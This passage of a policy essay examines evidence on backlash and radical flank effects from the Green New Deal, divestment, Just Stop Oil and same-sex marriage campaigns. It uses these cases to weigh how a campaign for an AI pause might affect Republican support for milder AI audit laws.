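About 35% of Republicans watched Fox regularly. In April, 22% of them and 56% of other Republicans were supportive, so support among all Republicans was roughly 44%, down 20 points in four months. The party gap grew from 28 points to about 48, entirely because Republican support fell.

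Gustafson and colleagues think Fox News was a likely cause of the 20-point fall among Republicans. In the week before the Senate voted on the plan, Fox ran more prime-time segments about it than CNN and MSNBC combined. Republicans who watched Fox were more likely to know about the plan and to oppose it, even after the researchers controlled for other explanations. But the researchers concede that regular viewers may also follow politics more closely and hear criticism elsewhere. Fox viewing can also explain only part of the fall, because nearly half of it happened among Republicans who rarely or never watched the channel. Regular viewers account for about 11 points (0.35 × 32) and the others for about 10 (0.65 × 15).

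Some of these Republicans may have reacted to the plan itself rather than to its sponsors. DeSmog's *Green New Deal Has Broad Bipartisan Support* (2019) pointed out that the first survey did not connect the plan with either party. The survey's description also left out the resolution's more left-wing promises, such as a guaranteed job for everyone, which a conservative could dislike whoever proposed them. Other Republicans heard false claims about the plan. Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal?* mentions one, that it would ban hamburgers. Two surveys can't separate the effect of the party label from the effects of the plan's contents and the rumours.

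The polls on pausing AI closely resemble the first Green New Deal survey, which also left out the drawbacks. The Green New Deal began with more support than a pause has now, so a pause could lose Republican support within months even if it starts with a two-thirds majority.

Yet the data-centre moratorium had the same co-sponsor, and Annenberg's second survey, begun nearly three months later, found no similar turn among Republicans against AI regulation or in favour of data centres. Perhaps Republicans had heard much less about the moratorium than about the Green New Deal, or cared more about what was being built near their homes. The bill to ban superintelligence is a better comparison because superintelligence is remote from daily life. The bill came out on 23 September, so an equivalent test would need a survey in late January 2027.

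### The milder climate laws that followed

Gustafson and colleagues did not ask about milder climate policies, so their surveys can't show whether the Green New Deal hurt those policies. Congress's record is more informative on that question.

Republican leaders brought the Green New Deal resolution to a vote on 26 March 2019 to embarrass Democrats. It lost 57 to 0, with most Democrats voting "present" to avoid taking a side. Those who voted against it included Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, among the most conservative Democrats in the Senate. In the 2020 election campaign, Joe Biden's website called the Green New Deal a "crucial framework", but he said in a debate that he did not support it and had his own plan. He used the bold demand to make a large climate programme look moderate, much as the radical flank theory predicts.

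Congress could still pass climate rules with Republican votes after the Senate voted on the Green New Deal. In December 2020, 21 months after that vote, President Trump signed a law to cut the production and import of hydrofluorocarbons by 85% over 15 years. These are very powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The law was easier to pass than most climate rules because many of the companies that make the equipment wanted it and few voters heard of it. But it put a binding limit on an industry, and the fight over the Green New Deal had not made it too embarrassing for Republicans to support.

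In August 2022 Congress passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered about $370 billion over ten years, mostly in tax credits for clean energy and electric cars. It passed the Senate by 51 to 50, with Manchin and Sinema providing the last two Democratic votes it needed. Rejecting the Green New Deal had done them no harm and had not stopped them from supporting something milder. This is a better result for campaigners than Leicht's account of moderates would suggest. Supporters of the Green New Deal could also argue that the law relied on public investment, as their plan did, rather than the carbon tax that economists had long preferred. But Democrats could pass it only because they had won two Senate seats in Georgia in January 2021, and they would probably have passed some climate law without the Green New Deal.

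No Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act. In July 2025 a Republican Congress ended its tax credits for electric cars and home improvements and cut short those for wind and solar power, but kept much of its support for nuclear power and batteries. These changes were part of the same tax and spending bill from which the Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws. In 2024, eighteen House Republicans had asked their Speaker not to repeal all the energy credits, because companies were already building factories in their districts. Nearly all of those still in the House voted for the 2025 bill.

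A law that one party passes alone is vulnerable whatever activists have said, so the repeal doesn't prove that the Green New Deal did any damage. The wording of an order that Trump signed on his first day back in office is better evidence. Under the heading "Terminating the Green New Deal", it froze spending under the Inflation Reduction Act and the 2021 infrastructure law, though neither was the Green New Deal and 19 Republican senators had voted for the infrastructure law. K. McConnell, who studied rural Americans' support for climate policy, notes that the phrase may have become a partisan cue. Democrats had kept it out of the Inflation Reduction Act's name, but Trump applied it to the law anyway. An opponent of AI audits could similarly call an audit law "the Sanders pause", no matter who had written it.

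AI campaigners can't copy the way the 2022 climate law passed. It got through the Senate without Republican votes because it dealt with taxes and spending, which special rules allow the Senate to pass with only 51 votes. A law that mainly requires companies to test their models would need 60 votes and Trump's signature, so an AI audit bill in 2027 couldn't pass without Republican support.

### Democrats' climate messages and Republican doubt

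Republicans doubted climate science much less in the 1990s than they did later. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that Democratic politicians caused much of this change by talking about the subject, because Republicans became less inclined to believe the warnings when they saw Democrats giving them.

Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism for each quarter from 2001 to 2014 and each year from 1986. They used software to count possible influences on scepticism in the news over the same periods, including statements by politicians of each party. Scepticism moved with these statements, especially those by Democrats, including among Republicans. To test whether the statements could cause scepticism, they ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans.

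The experiment matters because the polls leave the cause uncertain. The quarterly series has only 56 data points and the annual series only 29, and many things changed in those years. Democrats might have talked more about climate change when they were proposing laws, and Republicans might have been reacting to the laws rather than to the talk.

An older explanation is that oil companies and conservative media taught Republicans to doubt climate science. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, argues in response that even mainstream conservative outlets had a mixed record, and that Republicans mostly heard about the dangers of climate change from politicians with opposing views. The two explanations can overlap, since a Fox News segment attacking Ocasio-Cortez is conservative media and also shows viewers where a Democrat stands.

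Some beliefs don't depend on politicians. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler 2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives but had no effect on whether they rejected evolution. Many of them presumably got their view of evolution from church or family long before they heard a politician mention it. Few people have a view of superintelligence from either source, so opinions about it are probably closer to those about climate change.

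If Merkley and Stecula are right, the boldness of a demand matters less than Leicht thinks. Most of the Democratic messages in their data came years before the Green New Deal, when leading Democrats were asking for fairly mild measures. In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits, an approach John McCain had backed as the Republican presidential candidate the year before. Only eight House Republicans voted for it, and it never passed the Senate. A campaign for AI audits led entirely by Democrats could also split the parties, even if nobody called for a pause.

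### Divestment changed the news, then brought hostile laws

In 2012 the writer Bill McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in an article for Rolling Stone, and his group 350.org began pressing universities to sell their shares in it. Roberts (2017) reported in *The McKibben effect* that 749 institutions with about $5.53 trillion in investments had joined by September 2017. But the campaign had little effect on the companies' share prices.

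In The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment*, Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman describe their study of whether the divestment campaign affected public debate. They used software to analyse about 42,000 articles on climate change, published from 2011 to 2015, and mapped which people and ideas appeared together. An idea is central on such a map if it is closely connected to other well-connected ideas.

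Before the second half of 2012, divestment was peripheral to the climate change debate, and liberal and conservative ideas were about equally central. Divestment and liberal ideas then became much more central. The University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* reports average increases in centrality of 97% for liberal ideas and 134% for a carbon tax. The scores fell for three quarters from late 2014 but stayed above their starting point. Schifeling and Hoffman see this as a positive radical flank effect, in which a demand to shut down an industry made a tax on it look ordinary.

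Unusually, the study tested the effect of a radical demand on a whole national debate, but it had no comparison group. Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York City at the end of October 2012, just as the scores began to climb, and severe weather was one of the liberal topics that became more central. Another was "carbon pollution", a phrase President Obama used repeatedly when he announced his own climate plan in June 2013. The storm or Obama's announcement could have caused some of the rise without McKibben's influence. Congress has still not passed a carbon tax, and a high score for the idea doesn't mean approval, because editorials against it can raise the score too.

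Schifeling and Hoffman also noticed that some radical ideas have much less effect. Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything*, which attacked capitalism, hardly changed the debate. They suggest that divestment did better because investors could restate it in financial terms. If governments are going to limit emissions, companies own coal and oil that they will never be able to sell, and a prudent investor should worry about these "stranded assets". Soon the governor of the Bank of England was discussing the risk. The case for an AI pause might also be restated in financial terms, for instance by insurers who ask what an uncontrolled system could cost them.

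But the study covers newspapers only up to 2015. In December 2021, a former Texas legislator presented a model bill against boycotts of fossil fuel companies to a conservative network of state politicians, according to *The Republican war against fossil fuel divestment*, an article by Shaw on a progressive website. The bill became part of a wider campaign against ESG investing, which takes environmental and social factors into account. ESG Dive, a trade publication, cites a count of 482 bills and resolutions against ESG investing in 42 states since 2021, of which 52 became law. Ballotpedia found that the number of laws against boycotts peaked at 12 in 2023, and that states were still dividing by party over ESG in 2026.

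These laws affect investors who never joined McKibben's divestment campaign. Davis Polk's *Survey of state law restrictions on ESG* explains that states have applied them to firms that merely have net-zero goals or offer customers a fund without fossil fuels. Most of the laws exempt firms that avoid fossil fuels for an ordinary business purpose. That should cover concern about stranded assets, the argument that made divestment respectable at the Bank of England, but Texas and Arkansas have rejected it from some firms.

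Students who had asked their universities to sell shares can be blamed for only part of this. By 2021 the largest asset managers had made climate promises, and a new Democratic president supported them, so Republicans had bigger targets than the students. Still, nine years after McKibben made his radical demand, moderate investors lost business in several states under laws aimed at it. Neither the study of newspapers nor any survey from those years could have detected that.

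### A motorway blockade and its aftermath

Just Stop Oil, a British group founded in 2022, wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its methods were more radical than its demand. For a week in November 2022, its members climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic.

Social Change Lab, a research group that knew about the protest in advance, hired YouGov to survey the same people before and after it. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Ostarek and colleagues later published the results in Nature Sustainability (2024).

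The United Nations climate conference took place in the same fortnight and could have caused the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. So the researchers checked whether support had grown more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, and it had. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support, but average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. Even if the link is causal, greater awareness explains only about 0.02 points (0.09 × 0.21), or about a third, of the small 0.06-point rise in support.

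Support for climate policies did not rise with growing awareness of Just Stop Oil. The association was slightly negative (−0.05), though this could easily be chance. There were also signs of division. Greater knowledge of Just Stop Oil tended to go with more support for climate policies among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among people who did not. This pattern was clear in comparisons between people, but not in changes in the same people over the two weeks. The results are similar to those of the flank experiments, in which moderates gained goodwill but their policies did not. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a less favourable result from another experiment, in which support for climate policies fell and the moderate group gained nothing.

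For *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) followed the group for three years and found that it was famous, disliked and poorly understood. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have belonged to other civil disobedience groups. In a survey of 250 people, which was not nationally representative, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. Among the public, 16% viewed it favourably, compared with 33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters.

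Right-leaning newspapers contributed to this. The Daily Mail mentioned the group in over 2,500 articles, and 31% of those in print contained a word such as "zealots", "clowns" or "idiot". But oil licences also got more attention. British newspapers mentioned them in 106 articles in March 2023 and in 1,304 that August, after a summer of protests at sporting events.

By then the two main parties had taken opposite sides. Labour promised to stop issuing new licences. The Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, wanted more of them and called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it. By July more people opposed it, mostly because Conservative voters had turned against it, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters had become slightly more supportive. In August 2023 there was a good case that the protests had backfired.

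That case is much weaker now. Labour won the 2024 election and has kept to its policy, and by February 2025 a ban once again had more supporters than opponents. Berglund and colleagues doubt that Just Stop Oil caused even the temporary loss of support, since few people knew what it was demanding. They think Conservative voters were listening to their own government's arguments about energy security. They are less confident that the group had no effect on protest law, because ministers used it to justify tougher penalties, which also apply to other protesters.

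### Same-sex marriage: opinion improved while the law got worse

*Should we fear opinion backlash on gay marriage?* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) points out that people have often told disadvantaged groups not to ask for too much in case they provoke a backlash. Some people who gave this advice about same-sex marriage were on the campaigners' side. After the 2004 election, the Democratic senator Dianne Feinstein said the issue had been "too much, too fast, too soon". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal on the Supreme Court, also worried publicly about backlash.

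*Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2015), by the same four political scientists, tested whether the worry was justified. It defines backlash as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion against a policy or group, in response to an event that threatens the status quo. In the first experiment, 2,402 people recruited online each read one of four invented news stories. In one, a court in Oregon had legalised same-sex marriage, and in another the state's legislature had. The third described a gay pride parade, and the fourth, for comparison, was about gun control. The participants then said whether they supported same-sex marriage, how much the issue mattered to them and how warmly they felt towards gay people.

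None of the stories made people more hostile. The researchers also found no backlash when they looked separately at those most likely to react badly, including evangelical Christians. Readers might have dismissed an invented story, so the researchers repeated part of the study in June 2013, days after the Supreme Court struck down most of a federal law against recognising same-sex marriages and let them resume in California. *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016) reports that opinions after these famous rulings were almost the same as before.

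These results are good evidence about the public, though they come from 2013, when about half of Americans already supported same-sex marriage. A survey taken within days can't show what happens over months, which is how long Republicans took to abandon the Green New Deal. The researchers also found no backlash in polls from earlier years, but their definition excludes any backlash that was brief. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage fell from 42% in 2004 to 37% in 2005, which may have been chance, then reached 46% in 2007.

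The law moved in the opposite direction. Massachusetts became the first state to allow same-sex marriages in May 2004, after a ruling by its highest court. By the end of that year, voters in 13 other states had written bans into their constitutions, and by 2012 about 30 states had done so. These bans could pass without anyone changing their mind. If 58% of a state's voters already oppose same-sex marriage, a ban will pass once someone puts it on the ballot. A demand can therefore do serious damage that opinion surveys would not detect, by giving opponents a reason to use a majority they already have.

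In *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, a later book, Bishin and colleagues argue that what people mistake for a public backlash is opposition leaders, mainly white evangelicals, organising against gay rights in pursuit of their own political goals. The distinction matters less to the people affected, such as same-sex couples in Ohio, where voters banned same-sex marriage in 2004. For AI, the equivalent distinction is between voters turning away from regulation and opponents mobilising against it, and either can ruin a moderate rule's chances of passing.

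The demand for same-sex marriage did set back moderate rules in some states. Most of the 2004 marriage bans also prohibited civil unions, which gave couples most of the same legal rights under another name. Elsewhere the demand seems to have made civil unions easier to pass. In October 2004 President George W. Bush, who wanted a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage, said he didn't object to states allowing civil unions. The next year Connecticut's legislature created them without a court order, and a Republican governor signed the law. The fracking campaigns in Texas and Colorado also had opposite effects on compromise.

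In June 2015 the Supreme Court struck down state bans on same-sex marriage, making it legal nationwide. Congress passed a law protecting it in 2022, with the votes of 12 Republican senators. But the parties have since moved apart. Gallup found that Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025.

Elmore is right that opinion on same-sex marriage changed further and faster than almost anyone expected. But its supporters won in court in 2015, so they did not need 60 senators. AI campaigners would have to win in Congress, because a judge is unlikely to order a halt to training frontier models.

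### Messengers, media and patience

Any verdict on these campaigns depends a good deal on its date.

| Campaign | Who carried the demand | Judged early | Judged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green New Deal | A Democratic member of Congress | 2019: Republican support down 20 points | 2022: a major climate law. 2025: much of it repealed |
| Divestment | A writer and students | 2015: a carbon tax more central in the news | 2023: hostile laws at their peak |
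| Just Stop Oil | Activists outside the parties | July 2023: more people against a licence ban than for it | February 2025: more people for it again |
| Same-sex marriage | Couples, lawyers and judges | 2004: bans in 13 states | 2015: legal nationwide |

Whether a demand splits the parties seems to depend partly on who promotes it. Democratic leaders avoided backing same-sex marriage for years. John Kerry opposed it when he ran for president in 2004, and Obama endorsed it only in May 2012, a year after Gallup first found a majority in favour. People had time to change their minds before supporting it became a matter of party loyalty. The Green New Deal and the first AI pause bill, however, each had a famous Democratic sponsor before most voters had heard of them. But keeping politicians out doesn't reliably stop opponents from tying a campaign to a party. Conservative ministers associated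 Just Stop Oil with Labour even though the campaign had no politicians.

Partisan media can spread a party label quickly, as Fox News probably did with the Green New Deal in 2019. But same-sex marriage gained support despite years of hostile coverage on conservative television and radio. Many Americans had a gay relative or colleague and could judge for themselves. They can't judge a training run from personal experience, so in this respect a pause is more like the Green New Deal. On the other hand, the Green New Deal had no equivalent of Steve Bannon, who tells a conservative audience that AI needs to slow down. If Fox began to cover Sanders's superintelligence ban as heavily as it covered the Green New Deal, Republican support for a pause could fall just as fast. It is harder to say whether support for audits would fall too, because nobody measured the equivalent for the Green New Deal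 in 2019.

How long campaigners can wait depends on when they expect AI to become dangerous. Supporters of same-sex marriage lost in state after state for about eight years before they won, and most of the harm from the state bans ended when the bans did. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems in 2040 could accept a similar setback in return for a larger change in public opinion. Many pause campaigners expect such systems within a few years, so eight years of bans on moderate AI rules would be a disaster for them, whatever the public thought by the end.
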